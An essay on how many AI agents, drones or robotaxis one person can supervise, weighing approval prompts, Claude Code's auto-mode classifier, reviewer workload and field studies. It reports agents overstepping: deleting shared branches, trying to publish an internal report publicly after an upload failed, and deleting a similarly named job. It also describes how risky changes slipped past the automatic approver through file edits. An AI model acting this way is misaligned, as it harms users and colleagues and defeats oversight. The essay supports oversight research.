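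At a late checkpoint, the person has better evidence for a decision but fewer options left. Requiring approval for every action doesn't solve this problem, because it shortens neglect time to the length of one action. In the earlier example, 20 agents took 600 actions an hour, so each agent would stop every two minutes. Approving all 600 actions would take 50 minutes at 5 seconds each, or five hours at 30 seconds each.

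### Waiting for consent or acting unless stopped

When the supervisor is overloaded, an agent under management by consent waits and work is lost, whereas an agent under management by exception goes ahead without its actions being checked.

Suppose that each request takes an average of 1 minute to judge, the supervisor is busy 70 percent of the time, and agents may act if nobody objects within 30 seconds. In the simplest queueing model, 60 percent of requests would wait more than 30 seconds before the supervisor looked at them. Extending the deadline to 10 minutes would cut this to 3.5 percent, but any action that nobody approved early would then happen 10 minutes late. A short veto period therefore works only if the supervisor has plenty of spare time, which someone supervising as many agents as possible would not have.

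*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared management by consent and management by exception with manual control. Twelve people supervised one, two and four simulated drones. The software's advice was always correct for some participants and wrong 5 percent of the time for others, and they weren't told which to expect. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over the other two methods. That fits the later drone experiment, in which a 30-second veto led to more attacks on friendly targets. Both experiments were small, and four drones is far below the fleet sizes at which waiting for consent would cause the most delay.

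Asking for consent also doesn't ensure that people understand what they are agreeing to. In a survey of airline pilots, Olson and Sarter (2000) found that most preferred automation that asked first, although this depended on workload, time pressure and how critical the task was. Their flight simulator study of 30 pilots, *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), found that pilots often failed to notice when an instruction from air traffic control conflicted with their other goals, or when the automation carried it out incorrectly, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected, as the agent that deleted shared branches did.

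Users of AI agents seem to drift from consent towards exception as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to around 9 percent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

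Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasised how small the increase was. Neither interpretation shows how well these users supervise, because they may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and nobody counted the harmful actions they failed to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

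### Does approving the plan make the result right?

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the agent sets out everything it intends to do and the user can edit, approve or reject the plan before anything happens. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of requests to carry out a single action, so they evidently give plans more thought. Some users will reject a plan because they changed their minds or preferred another approach, though, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many plans are faulty.

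The largest experiment on the question is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 participants used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. The study varied whether people could take part in planning, execution, both or neither. The agents worked well when a good plan was combined with the necessary human involvement during execution, so a good plan alone did not guarantee a correct result. Plans that merely looked plausible also misled people about how far they could trust the agent, so a supervisor who feels reassured after reading a plan may have learned little about how the agent will perform.

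In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but Anthropic's approval software blocked the attempt. Anyone who had approved a plan to upload the report to the internal drive would have been right to do so, but would have had no chance to object to the fallback.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI (2025) has the user approve plans and risky actions, and lets the agent ask for help midway. In a test on general research questions, help from a simulated user raised accuracy from 30 to 52 percent, and the agent asked for it in only about a tenth of tasks. The simulated user was another AI model that had information the agent lacked, and it was never tired or busy with other agents. A human supervisor might know less and answer later, so the test doesn't show that so little human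 attention would improve accuracy as much.

Cocoa, a system by Feng and colleagues, lets a person and an agent divide the steps of a plan. In a laboratory study, sixteen researchers found the agent easier to steer with Cocoa than with a chat interface, and found Cocoa no harder to use. These findings reflect how much control the participants felt they had. The study did not establish whether they caught more of the agent's errors or could have run a second agent at the same time.

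Together, these studies support using plan approval to prevent misunderstandings, with a later checkpoint for actions the plan didn't cover. None of them estimates how many agents one person could supervise this way.

### How often people approve without looking

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and the figure had reached 97 percent by August 2026. These rates don't prove approval fatigue, in which people approve requests with little scrutiny after many routine ones, because most of the requests may have been harmless. A test of whether people are paying attention has to include requests they ought to refuse.

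Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do programming tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers refused. Anthropic's approval software blocked 937 of the same commands.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number of commands | Share |
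|---|---|---|
| Both the software and the tester | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the software | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

The first and last rows follow from the totals that Anthropic published. They show that adding a human check would have helped little. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the software let through, so requiring approval from both the software and a tester would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

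Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue doesn't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers had less to lose than a programmer protecting their own work, which probably lowered their scores. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the comparison leaves out wrong refusals. The results come from a company that was about to make its approval software the default. An independent repeat of the test, with people working on their own projects, would be more useful than measuring approval rates again.

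Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the approval step altogether. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules approved almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Because Claude Code had asked about everything, many users ended up with less protection than if it had asked about only a few things.

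Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment supports the claim about individual approvals. The experiment offers much less support for the alternative of letting people monitor the agent and step in when needed, because nobody ran the same test on people who were monitoring.

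### Sorting actions by risk

If people can give proper attention to only a few requests, those should be the ones where a mistake would be hard to undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents take cannot be undone, such as emailing a customer. If that share held for the 20 agents in the example, together they would ask for approval about five times an hour. The supervisor could spend two minutes on each request and use less than 10 minutes of every hour.

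By that calculation, one person could approve the irreversible actions of almost 90 agents in 42 minutes of each hour. The person could supervise far fewer agents than that, because automatic approval would not remove the agents' other questions, such as which approach to take or what an instruction means. Across half a million turns, Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

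The simplest way to sort actions is a fixed list. Users of Claude's apps can allow, block or require approval for each kind of action, and might let the agent read their calendar freely but have it ask before it sends an invitation. Claude Code's "auto mode" goes further and sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
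2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web access and changes outside the project, goes to a second AI model, which allows or blocks it.

In the third tier, software makes most of the decisions that a simpler scheme would send to a person. When the software blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, so most blocks don't interrupt anyone. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode has nevertheless spread quickly. By 12 November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

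One weakness of sorting by type of action is that the same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. Code that an agent routinely sends to a team's private repository would be leaked if sent to a public one. A file edit is easy to reverse until another program acts on the edited file. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which many risky changes got past the approval software because the agent made them by editing project files, which belong to the second tier.

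Permission can also change what counts as risky. Deleting a database is acceptable if the owner asked for it, but not if the agent decided to do it on its own. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether AI models that screen other agents' actions can tell the difference. Each scenario had four versions that differed in what the user had authorised. Three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 23 and 20 of 24 pairs. Another screening model returned an invalid answer on 67 of 160 inputs. When the screener gives no usable verdict, the designer again has to choose between making the agent wait and letting it act.

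### What automatic approvers miss

Claude Code's approval software works in two stages. A fast filter first allows or blocks each action, leaning towards blocking. The model reasons through the case and makes a final decision only if the filter blocks the action. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

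| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage reduces interruptions but lets more faults through. Suppose these rates applied to the 20 agents, whose 600 actions an hour include three faulty ones. The fast filter alone would block about 51 harmless actions an hour and miss one fault every five hours. Both stages together would block only two or three harmless actions an hour but miss one fault every two hours. The two-stage miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9 and 30 percent.

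In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Olson and Sarter saw the same failure in pilots, but here the software, rather than the person, missed that a real approval didn't cover the action.

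The software receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. However, it also has no record of where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel a job by name, the software can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

Other tests give very different miss rates. The software missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases, it missed 12 percent before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterwards. In the stress test that Machine Heart describes, it missed 81 percent across 128 scenarios. Those scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure doesn't represent ordinary use, but the lower figures don't either. Obviously dangerous commands are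 easy to recognise, but software and people both have difficulty recognising when an agent has interpreted a vague request too broadly. Nobody has published results for the testers on the 128 scenarios.

Evidence from real use tentatively favours the software. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand might have done so because their work was riskier. The harm was also graded by an AI model, and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

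A missed case harms whoever owns what the agent damages. This is often the user, who would have had a chance to refuse the action under manual approval, but it can also be a colleague who never used the agent. In another example from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, but this requires users to recognise those changes in advance.

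As with filtered alerts, missed faults increase in proportion to the number of agents. If 20 agents produce one missed fault every two hours, 200 would produce five an hour, and the supervisor would receive no request about any of them. A team that measures only completed work will see a clear gain. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users of auto mode deliver about 25 percent more proposed code changes, though the heaviest users may have been the first to adopt it. Whether the practical limit on agents per supervisor has risen depends on whether the standard is a percentage of faults caught or a number missed per hour. Software that catches 83 percent of faults meets an 80 percent standard at any fleet size, but a standard of at most one missed fault an hour would limit the fleet to 40 agents.

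### Limiting the reviewer's load

Approval systems usually limit what an agent may do, but not how much work they create for the person supervising it. In Claude Code, three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, return the agent to manual approval. This protects against an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 actions. But the rule is the same however busy the user is, and a surge in blocked actions could return many agents to manual approval at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that motivate the work.

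A reviewer-load budget would limit how much time the supervisor spends on approvals each hour. Suppose that 20 agents each need five decisions an hour and that deciding properly takes one minute, for a total of 100 minutes of review. If the budget is 42 minutes, the system sends the supervisor 42 requests and holds the other 58. Agents whose requests are held pause or switch to work that needs no approval. The supervisor then makes about as many decisions as eight agents need.

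The budget does reduce the amount of completed work, which gives back the capacity gained by adding agents. Without it, all 20 agents could keep working, because the supervisor would get through 100 requests in 42 minutes by spending 25 seconds on each. But if a proper decision takes a minute, the work of the other 12 agents would depend on approvals that nobody had time to consider. With the budget, that shortage of review time appears as a queue rather than later as faults.

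The objection is stronger when most requests are harmless. Pausing 12 agents so that someone can carefully approve a series of routine commands delays their work needlessly and leads the reviewer to assume that nothing is ever wrong. Sending fewer requests would remedy this. Pausing does little harm if the system only holds back new tasks, but freezing an agent halfway through a database change could leave the data in a worse state than either finishing the change or never starting it.

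Limiting the number of approval requests can't make up for ineffective review. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even at the start of a session, so with a limit of a few dozen prompts each, they would still have caught only about 17 percent at best. Fewer requests help only if each one gives the reviewer enough information and reason to refuse dangerous commands.

Mitchell and colleagues, in their position paper on oversight of AI agents, list several ways to improve approvals. In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. Because the actions have already happened, this suits only reversible ones. They also suggest breaks, rotation between reviewers, and having someone other than the person who benefits from the agent's output approve it. The last measure would address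 a conflict that most users of AI agents face, because the person who approves a command usually also wants the task finished.

Their most useful proposal for setting a budget is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester. An organisation could do it continuously and lower the number of requests per hour until the catch rate met its standard. Reviewers might reasonably dislike being tested this way, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance or performance scores. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who reliably refuses a command to erase a disk may still approve one that deletes a colleague's branches.

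## Has one person supervised a hundred machines?

One person has directed more than a hundred simulated vehicles at once and has been in charge of about 90 physical ones in the field. This was during a military exercise in November 2021, and the commander gave most orders to groups of vehicles. In a later simulator study, delivery-drone pilots were about as busy with 76 drones as with 30. Both studies focused on the supervisor's workload, which is weak evidence of how many faults a supervisor would miss.

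### The exercise at Fort Campbell

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the OFFSET programme to develop large swarms of drones and ground robots for missions in towns. In the final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a team led by the contractor Raytheon BBN had to gather intelligence, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed markers represented clues, enemies and explosives, and some could disable a vehicle by radio.

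In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the team's two commanders, who mostly took turns. The commander couldn't see the real vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team prepared a mission plan before each shift. The commander started the plan's stages and added orders, called tactics, such as surveying a building.

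According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023), a single order to survey a building sent out five drones, four for the walls and one for the roof. Unless the commander named particular vehicles, software chose the nearest suitable ones. Each drone then planned its own route and flew home when it had finished or its battery ran low.

Adams and her co-authors answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, but the number of vehicles depends on what is counted. The team had hoped to bring 250 and brought 183. In the measured shifts, a lone commander never had more than 93 physical vehicles ready to deploy. On 16 November, the commander had 91 and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The addition of 30 simulated vehicles later brought the shift's total to 103 different vehicles. The next day, one commander had more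 than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out orders at the same time.

Fewer physical vehicles were active at any moment, because drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the simulated enemies quickly disabled many vehicles. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports that the project deployed up to 250 vehicles at once. That number must include simulated vehicles, since the physical fleet was smaller. The largest physical deployment, with 140 vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders working side by side.

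The commander also had help from other team members, who laid out the vehicles, watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on orders. One of them walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled drones. A team leader often told the commander which tactics to use. One person gave the orders to about 90 vehicles, but the operation needed a crew, so the exercise doesn't show that one person could run a fleet of that size alone.

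Both commanders had also helped develop the system. They had been on the project for four years and used the interface for several hours a week. A newly trained operator might therefore manage fewer vehicles than they did.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level, or 3.1 percent. (The paper gives 3.2 percent, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.)

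These estimates are rough. Directing a swarm is largely visual work, but the researchers couldn't measure visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker. Instead, they used an average from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. That value stayed the same even when the commander had more to look at, so the estimates may have missed some peaks in workload. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values in the normal range.

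Stress could push the scores the other way, because it raises heart rate. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the software sometimes reported heavy physical work from a commander who was hardly moving. Some of the overload measured that day was probably nervousness.

The average also combines very different shifts. Rain forced the team indoors on 11 November, and about a sixth of the estimates come from sessions in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. The table compares some of the shifts, using percentages calculated from the published counts.

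| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, indoors | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30, indoors | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 14 November | Up to 93 physical and 118 simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November, with visitors | 91 physical, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00, with network failures | Up to 81 physical and 125 simulated | 6.1% |
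| 18 November, 13:30, two commanders | 140 physical and 50 simulated | 0% for the one measured |

The highest share of overload came with only 26 vehicles, and one of the lowest with around 200. This suggests that the number of vehicles was a poor predictor of how busy the commander would be. But the shifts also differed in commander, mission and working sensors, so the table can't show that more vehicles are harmless.

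The peaks are more informative. On 16 November, the commander launched nearly the whole fleet at once, and many vehicles blocked each other's paths. The day's highest score, 70, came seven minutes into the shift, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck over the launch area and whether those flying home had finished their work or been disabled. The shift's longest overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

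The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came the next day with 30 simulated vehicles. The radio network kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue orders through a system that didn't respond properly. Later in that shift, some of the older drones began falling out of the sky in strong gusts. The display had stopped receiving the vehicles' positions, so the commander couldn't immediately order the others home.

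One commander described a similar failure, in which positions arrived at least half a minute late, as "flying blind". The lack of data on missed faults matters most here, because a supervisor whose display is out of date may have a normal workload only because they don't know that anything is wrong. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but not how many problems occurred or what share of them the commanders noticed in time.

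### Why group commands help, and where they stop helping

With group commands, the time spent giving orders depends on the number of groups. The time spent on exceptions still depends on the number of vehicles, if each one runs into trouble independently:

supervision time = groups × time per group + vehicles × time on exceptions per vehicle

Suppose 100 drones work in 20 groups. Each group needs three orders an hour, and each order takes 20 seconds, so giving orders takes 20 minutes of every hour. If each drone also has one problem every two hours that takes a minute to solve, the problems take another 50 minutes. The supervisor has 70 minutes of work in every hour. Doubling the size of the groups would save 10 minutes, but halving the number of problems would save 25.

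The commanders' comments fit this account. Both said choosing individual vehicles added to their workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". In some shifts, the software that assigned vehicles didn't distinguish between physical and simulated drones. A commander who wanted to launch only simulated ones had to pick them out by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. That commander said that whenever the automatic assignment was unreliable, it left no attention for anything else.

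Group commands also let a team change the behaviour of many machines at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another swarm system in the same programme, whose drones landed wherever there was room when their batteries ran low. Before the final exercise, its developers changed the landing tactic so that the drones returned to a chosen recovery point. They tested the change in simulation within two hours and used it the same day with more than 70 drones. But every drone could have repeated any error in the new tactic.

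One commander found the mission plans easy to run but felt very anxious at the start, because one wrong signal could do serious damage. When a supervisor gives orders to a group, the workload can be low because there are fewer decisions to make, but a mistake can do more damage because each decision affects more machines.

### Machines that have to work together

The fan-out formula leaves out the time a supervisor spends coordinating agents that depend on one another. For example, two robots carrying a beam can't be directed one after the other, because moving only one would make the beam fall.

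If a supervisor had to keep vehicles out of each other's way, the work could grow faster than the fleet, because 10 vehicles form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Only a few pairs are close together at any moment, but their number still rises steeply if more vehicles share the same space.

At Fort Campbell, software did most of this work. Drones climbed to randomly assigned heights between 25 and 50 metres, shared their positions and looked for clear routes. But satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, and all the vehicles started from a small area. A drone that couldn't find a clear route hovered while it kept looking, which drained its battery. If it stayed stuck, the commander could order a "nudge", which moved it a short distance before it tried again.

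When the software failed to coordinate the vehicles, the commander had to do it, often for many vehicles at once. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which adding vehicles to a swarm at first raised its total performance, although each vehicle did less. Beyond a certain size, the vehicles got in each other's way so much that total performance fell. A better display might show the commander where the congestion was, but a larger launch area or staggered departures would prevent some of it.

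Some tasks also required vehicles to act together. In the last shift, one target could be disabled only if several vehicles reached it at the same time. A commander ordered five drones to launch, but only one took off. It could not disable the target alone, so the commander had to start again. If the five drones had been surveying separate buildings, the one that launched would still have done a fifth of the work.

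Dividing up the town reduced the need for coordination. During that shift, another team's swarm worked in one half of the town, and the two commanders split the other half between them. One found the work easier than commanding alone, but the other found it harder because they had to tell each other their plans and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary.

### Delivery pilots with 30 and 76 drones

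In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested whether supervising more drones makes a pilot busier. The participants were pilots at Wing, a drone-delivery company. Its drones take orders, fly the route and return by themselves. Pilots watch the airspace and the weather and can pause deliveries, which stops new departures but lets drones already in flight finish their trips. They can also order drones to land immediately, but the experiment left out that option.

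Six pilots each completed two one-hour sessions on Wing's simulator. In the first, three pilots supervised drones flying from 10 bases, with an average of 27 in the air, and the other three supervised drones from 24 bases, with an average of 31 in the air. In the second, all six supervised drones from 24 bases, with an average of 76 in the air. Both sessions included ordinary periods, simulated encounters with crewed aircraft and a report of bad weather.

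The researchers first built a model to predict workload. It assumes that watching more drones takes longer but that each extra one adds less than the last:

workload = workload with one drone × (1 + r × ln(number of drones))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and r determines how quickly workload rises. The researchers set r at 0.5, based on earlier projects that included the DARPA exercise. With that value, watching 30 drones is 2.7 times as much work as watching one, and watching 76 is 3.2 times as much. Going from 30 drones to 76 therefore adds about 17 percent to the workload, compared with 153 percent if workload rose in proportion to the number of drones.

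| Average workload, with overload at 60 | Predicted | Estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 27 drones, 10 bases | 77.8 | 28.5 |
| 31 drones, 24 bases | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| 76 drones, 24 bases | 91.8 | 29.2 |

The model predicted overload in every condition, but the pilots' estimated workload stayed well below that level. The averages didn't show even the small increase predicted between fleet sizes. The model also predicted that two encounters with crewed aircraft would be the hardest part of the session, because it assumed pilots would handle them separately. The pilots' estimated workload during those encounters was about the same as in ordinary periods.

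The researchers attribute the high predictions to the modelling tool and the lack of good models for this kind of work. Changing r wouldn't have been enough to fix them, because the model assumes that the pilot's job is to scan the drones. These pilots mostly watched the map of crewed aircraft, which accounted for 67 percent of their looks at the four displays, compared with 29 percent for Wing's own display. The amount of crewed traffic over Dallas doesn't depend on how many delivery drones a pilot supervises.

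### Does the study refute the older theory?

The report concludes that its results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. The results are evidence against a fixed limit that applies to every kind of drone, but the fan-out formula doesn't set such a limit. If a drone needs one minute of attention in every ten hours of flight, the formula gives a fan-out of 601. Based on the formula, we would expect a pilot to be no busier with 76 highly autonomous drones than with 30.

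The study is also too small to show that fleet size has no effect. Each of the smaller fleets had only three pilots. Measuring workload every few seconds produces thousands of data points, but they come from only six people. The researchers did find a very small but statistically reliable increase in workload with more drones when two crewed aircraft appeared.

All the pilots supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice. They consulted their manuals and asked questions less often in the second session, and several said they hadn't known what to expect in the first. Practice could therefore have hidden an increase in workload from the extra drones. Giving half of the pilots the larger fleet first would have helped separate the two effects.

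The larger fleet also shrank during the study, from an average of 90 drones in the first week to 62 in the second, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Workload was similar in both weeks, which somewhat supports their conclusion. But the average of 76 combines two conditions, with only a few pilots in each.

Wing supplied the simulator, the pilots and the training site, and its staff triggered the simulated encounters. This made the test more realistic than one with students and an invented interface. But Wing would benefit from a favorable result, because pilots cost less per delivery if each can supervise more drones. A repeat of the test without Wing's involvement, using other companies' drones, would be more convincing.

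The pilots' responses to the weather report are the strongest evidence against the broad claim. The report was the only event that required them to act, since the researchers designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that the right decision was to carry on. In the first session, four of the six pilots hadn't responded correctly to the bad weather more than two minutes after the report changed, and three still hadn't after more than five and a half minutes.

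The researchers nevertheless describe the pilots' situation awareness as very good, because the pilots correctly answered more than 92 percent of the questions about it. Most of the questions were easy. Two of the three asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or operation soon, and "no" was almost always correct. When no dangerous aircraft was nearby, any aircraft on the map counted as a correct answer to the third. Pilots could therefore average a high score and still respond poorly to the one event that mattered.

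Most of the late responses came in the session with fewer drones, so they don't show that more drones make pilots slower. Responses improved in the second session, after the pilots had already seen one weather change. The display was a plain slide of coded text that replaced the pilots' usual weather tools, so a better alert might have helped a lot.

But a late response can do more harm with a larger fleet. Suppose each delivery flight takes 10 minutes. With 30 drones in the air, about three take off every minute, and with 76, between seven and eight do. A pilot who takes five and a half minutes to pause deliveries would send about 17 drones into dangerous wind with the smaller fleet and 42 with the larger one, despite being no busier. A standard would reflect this difference if it were based on the number of drones exposed to danger instead of the pilot's workload.

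A second phase of the research was meant to vary conditions more likely to cause trouble, such as the size of the area and how varied its terrain is. Varying these conditions could test the practical limit better than adding more drones. For instance, a pilot whose drones are spread across several weather zones can't protect them all by checking one weather report.

### When many machines ask for help at once

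Under Part 107, the basic US rules for small commercial drones, a pilot needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly more than one aircraft at a time. In August 2025, the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. These would shift some responsibility from the individual pilot to the operating company. Neither the DARPA exercise nor the Wing study provides a safe number of drones per person that a regulator could write into such rules. Both suggest that the number should depend on what the person has to do when something goes wrong.

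Waymo can run about 43 driverless taxis per remote assistant because few cars need help at any one time. If 300 of its 3,000 cars each needed help once over an hour, and each request took 30 seconds to answer, each of the 70 assistants would spend about two minutes helping. If the same 300 cars needed help at the same moment, clearing the queue would take two and a half minutes, and with 1,500 cars it would take 11 minutes.

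A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused this kind of surge. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service. It said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that some had sent requests for confirmation before proceeding. The sudden rise in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

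The cars could already treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so most of them didn't need help. They asked for it as a precaution, which adds little work when one signal fails but creates a backlog when hundreds do. More assistants would have shortened the queue, but most of the staff needed for a citywide power cut would be idle on ordinary days.

Because the requests had a common cause, one answer could have served many cars. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This resembles a group command, since people decide once how the fleet should respond instead of answering each car. It helps only with the part of the problem the cars share, and each car must still recognise whether a police officer is directing traffic at the intersection or a pedestrian has stepped into the road.

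## How many AI agents can one person supervise today?

Developers who run several AI coding agents at once mostly report handling two to four. That is far fewer than Waymo's 43 driverless taxis per remote assistant or the 76 drones that Wing's pilots supervised. Even two to four could be more than a person can supervise well. In one experiment, people missed nearly half of the wrong results even though they judged one at a time. The practical limit is unknown, because no published experiment seems to have varied the number of AI agents per person and measured both the completed work and the faults the person missed.

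### Why finished work takes so long to check

Delivery drones all do the same job, and a pilot can follow them on a map. AI agents running at the same time usually have different jobs, such as repairing a payment form and comparing suppliers. The same command rarely works for both, so group commands like those at Fort Campbell save little time.

The results are also harder to judge than a parcel delivery, which either reaches the right address or doesn't. A report or program can look finished and still be wrong in one line. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such open-ended work often has no single correct answer to check against.

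Agents also write code faster than people can read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that coding agents produce 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Ten minutes of an agent's output therefore takes 35 to 100 minutes to read. With 10 minutes of neglect time and 35 minutes of interaction time, the formula gives a fan-out of 1.3, so someone who read every line couldn't keep even two such agents busy.

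This is an extreme case, because agents also search files, run tests and rewrite their own code, and the supervisor only has to read the final code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted agents. Reading that much once would take between 4 and 17 hours a week. In the project the case study examines, reading all the code was not realistic, so control relied on tests, reviews by other agents, and a rulebook that incorporated lessons from earlier mistakes.

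A person may need to review an agent's work more than once. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed developers who felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. A result that takes 20 minutes to review can therefore take an hour if it needs two corrections.

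The length of the tasks an agent can complete is a poor guide to how long it can run unsupervised. Researchers often rate agents by the longest tasks they succeed at in half of attempts, measuring length by how long a person would need. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns that this rating is not how long an agent can safely be left unattended. An agent rated at eight hours fails about half of its eight-hour tasks, and it may go wrong in the first few minutes.

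### Agents running, work accepted and work checked

A developer running 20 agents might accept the work of 12 and properly check the work of four. Reports of large numbers of agents usually give only the number running.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at the same time on one of its internal platforms. Dividing this by the number of people who use the platform would not show how many agents each person can supervise. The figure doesn't measure how many agents produced work that anyone used, or how many results a person examined. Some agents may also take instructions from other agents, so one person's request could start many agents whose work that person never sees.

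OpenAI published a figure the same month that is closer to a measure of supervision. More than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed human intervention. But the figure doesn't measure how often people intervened or for how long, so it is compatible with very different fan-outs. If an agent works for six hours and then needs one 10-minute intervention, the fan-out is 37. If it instead needs 20 minutes of help after every hour of work, the fan-out is 4.

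It also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any that failed because nobody intervened. Intervening during a task is different from checking the result, so a task could count as a success that needed no help even if the result was faulty and nobody noticed.

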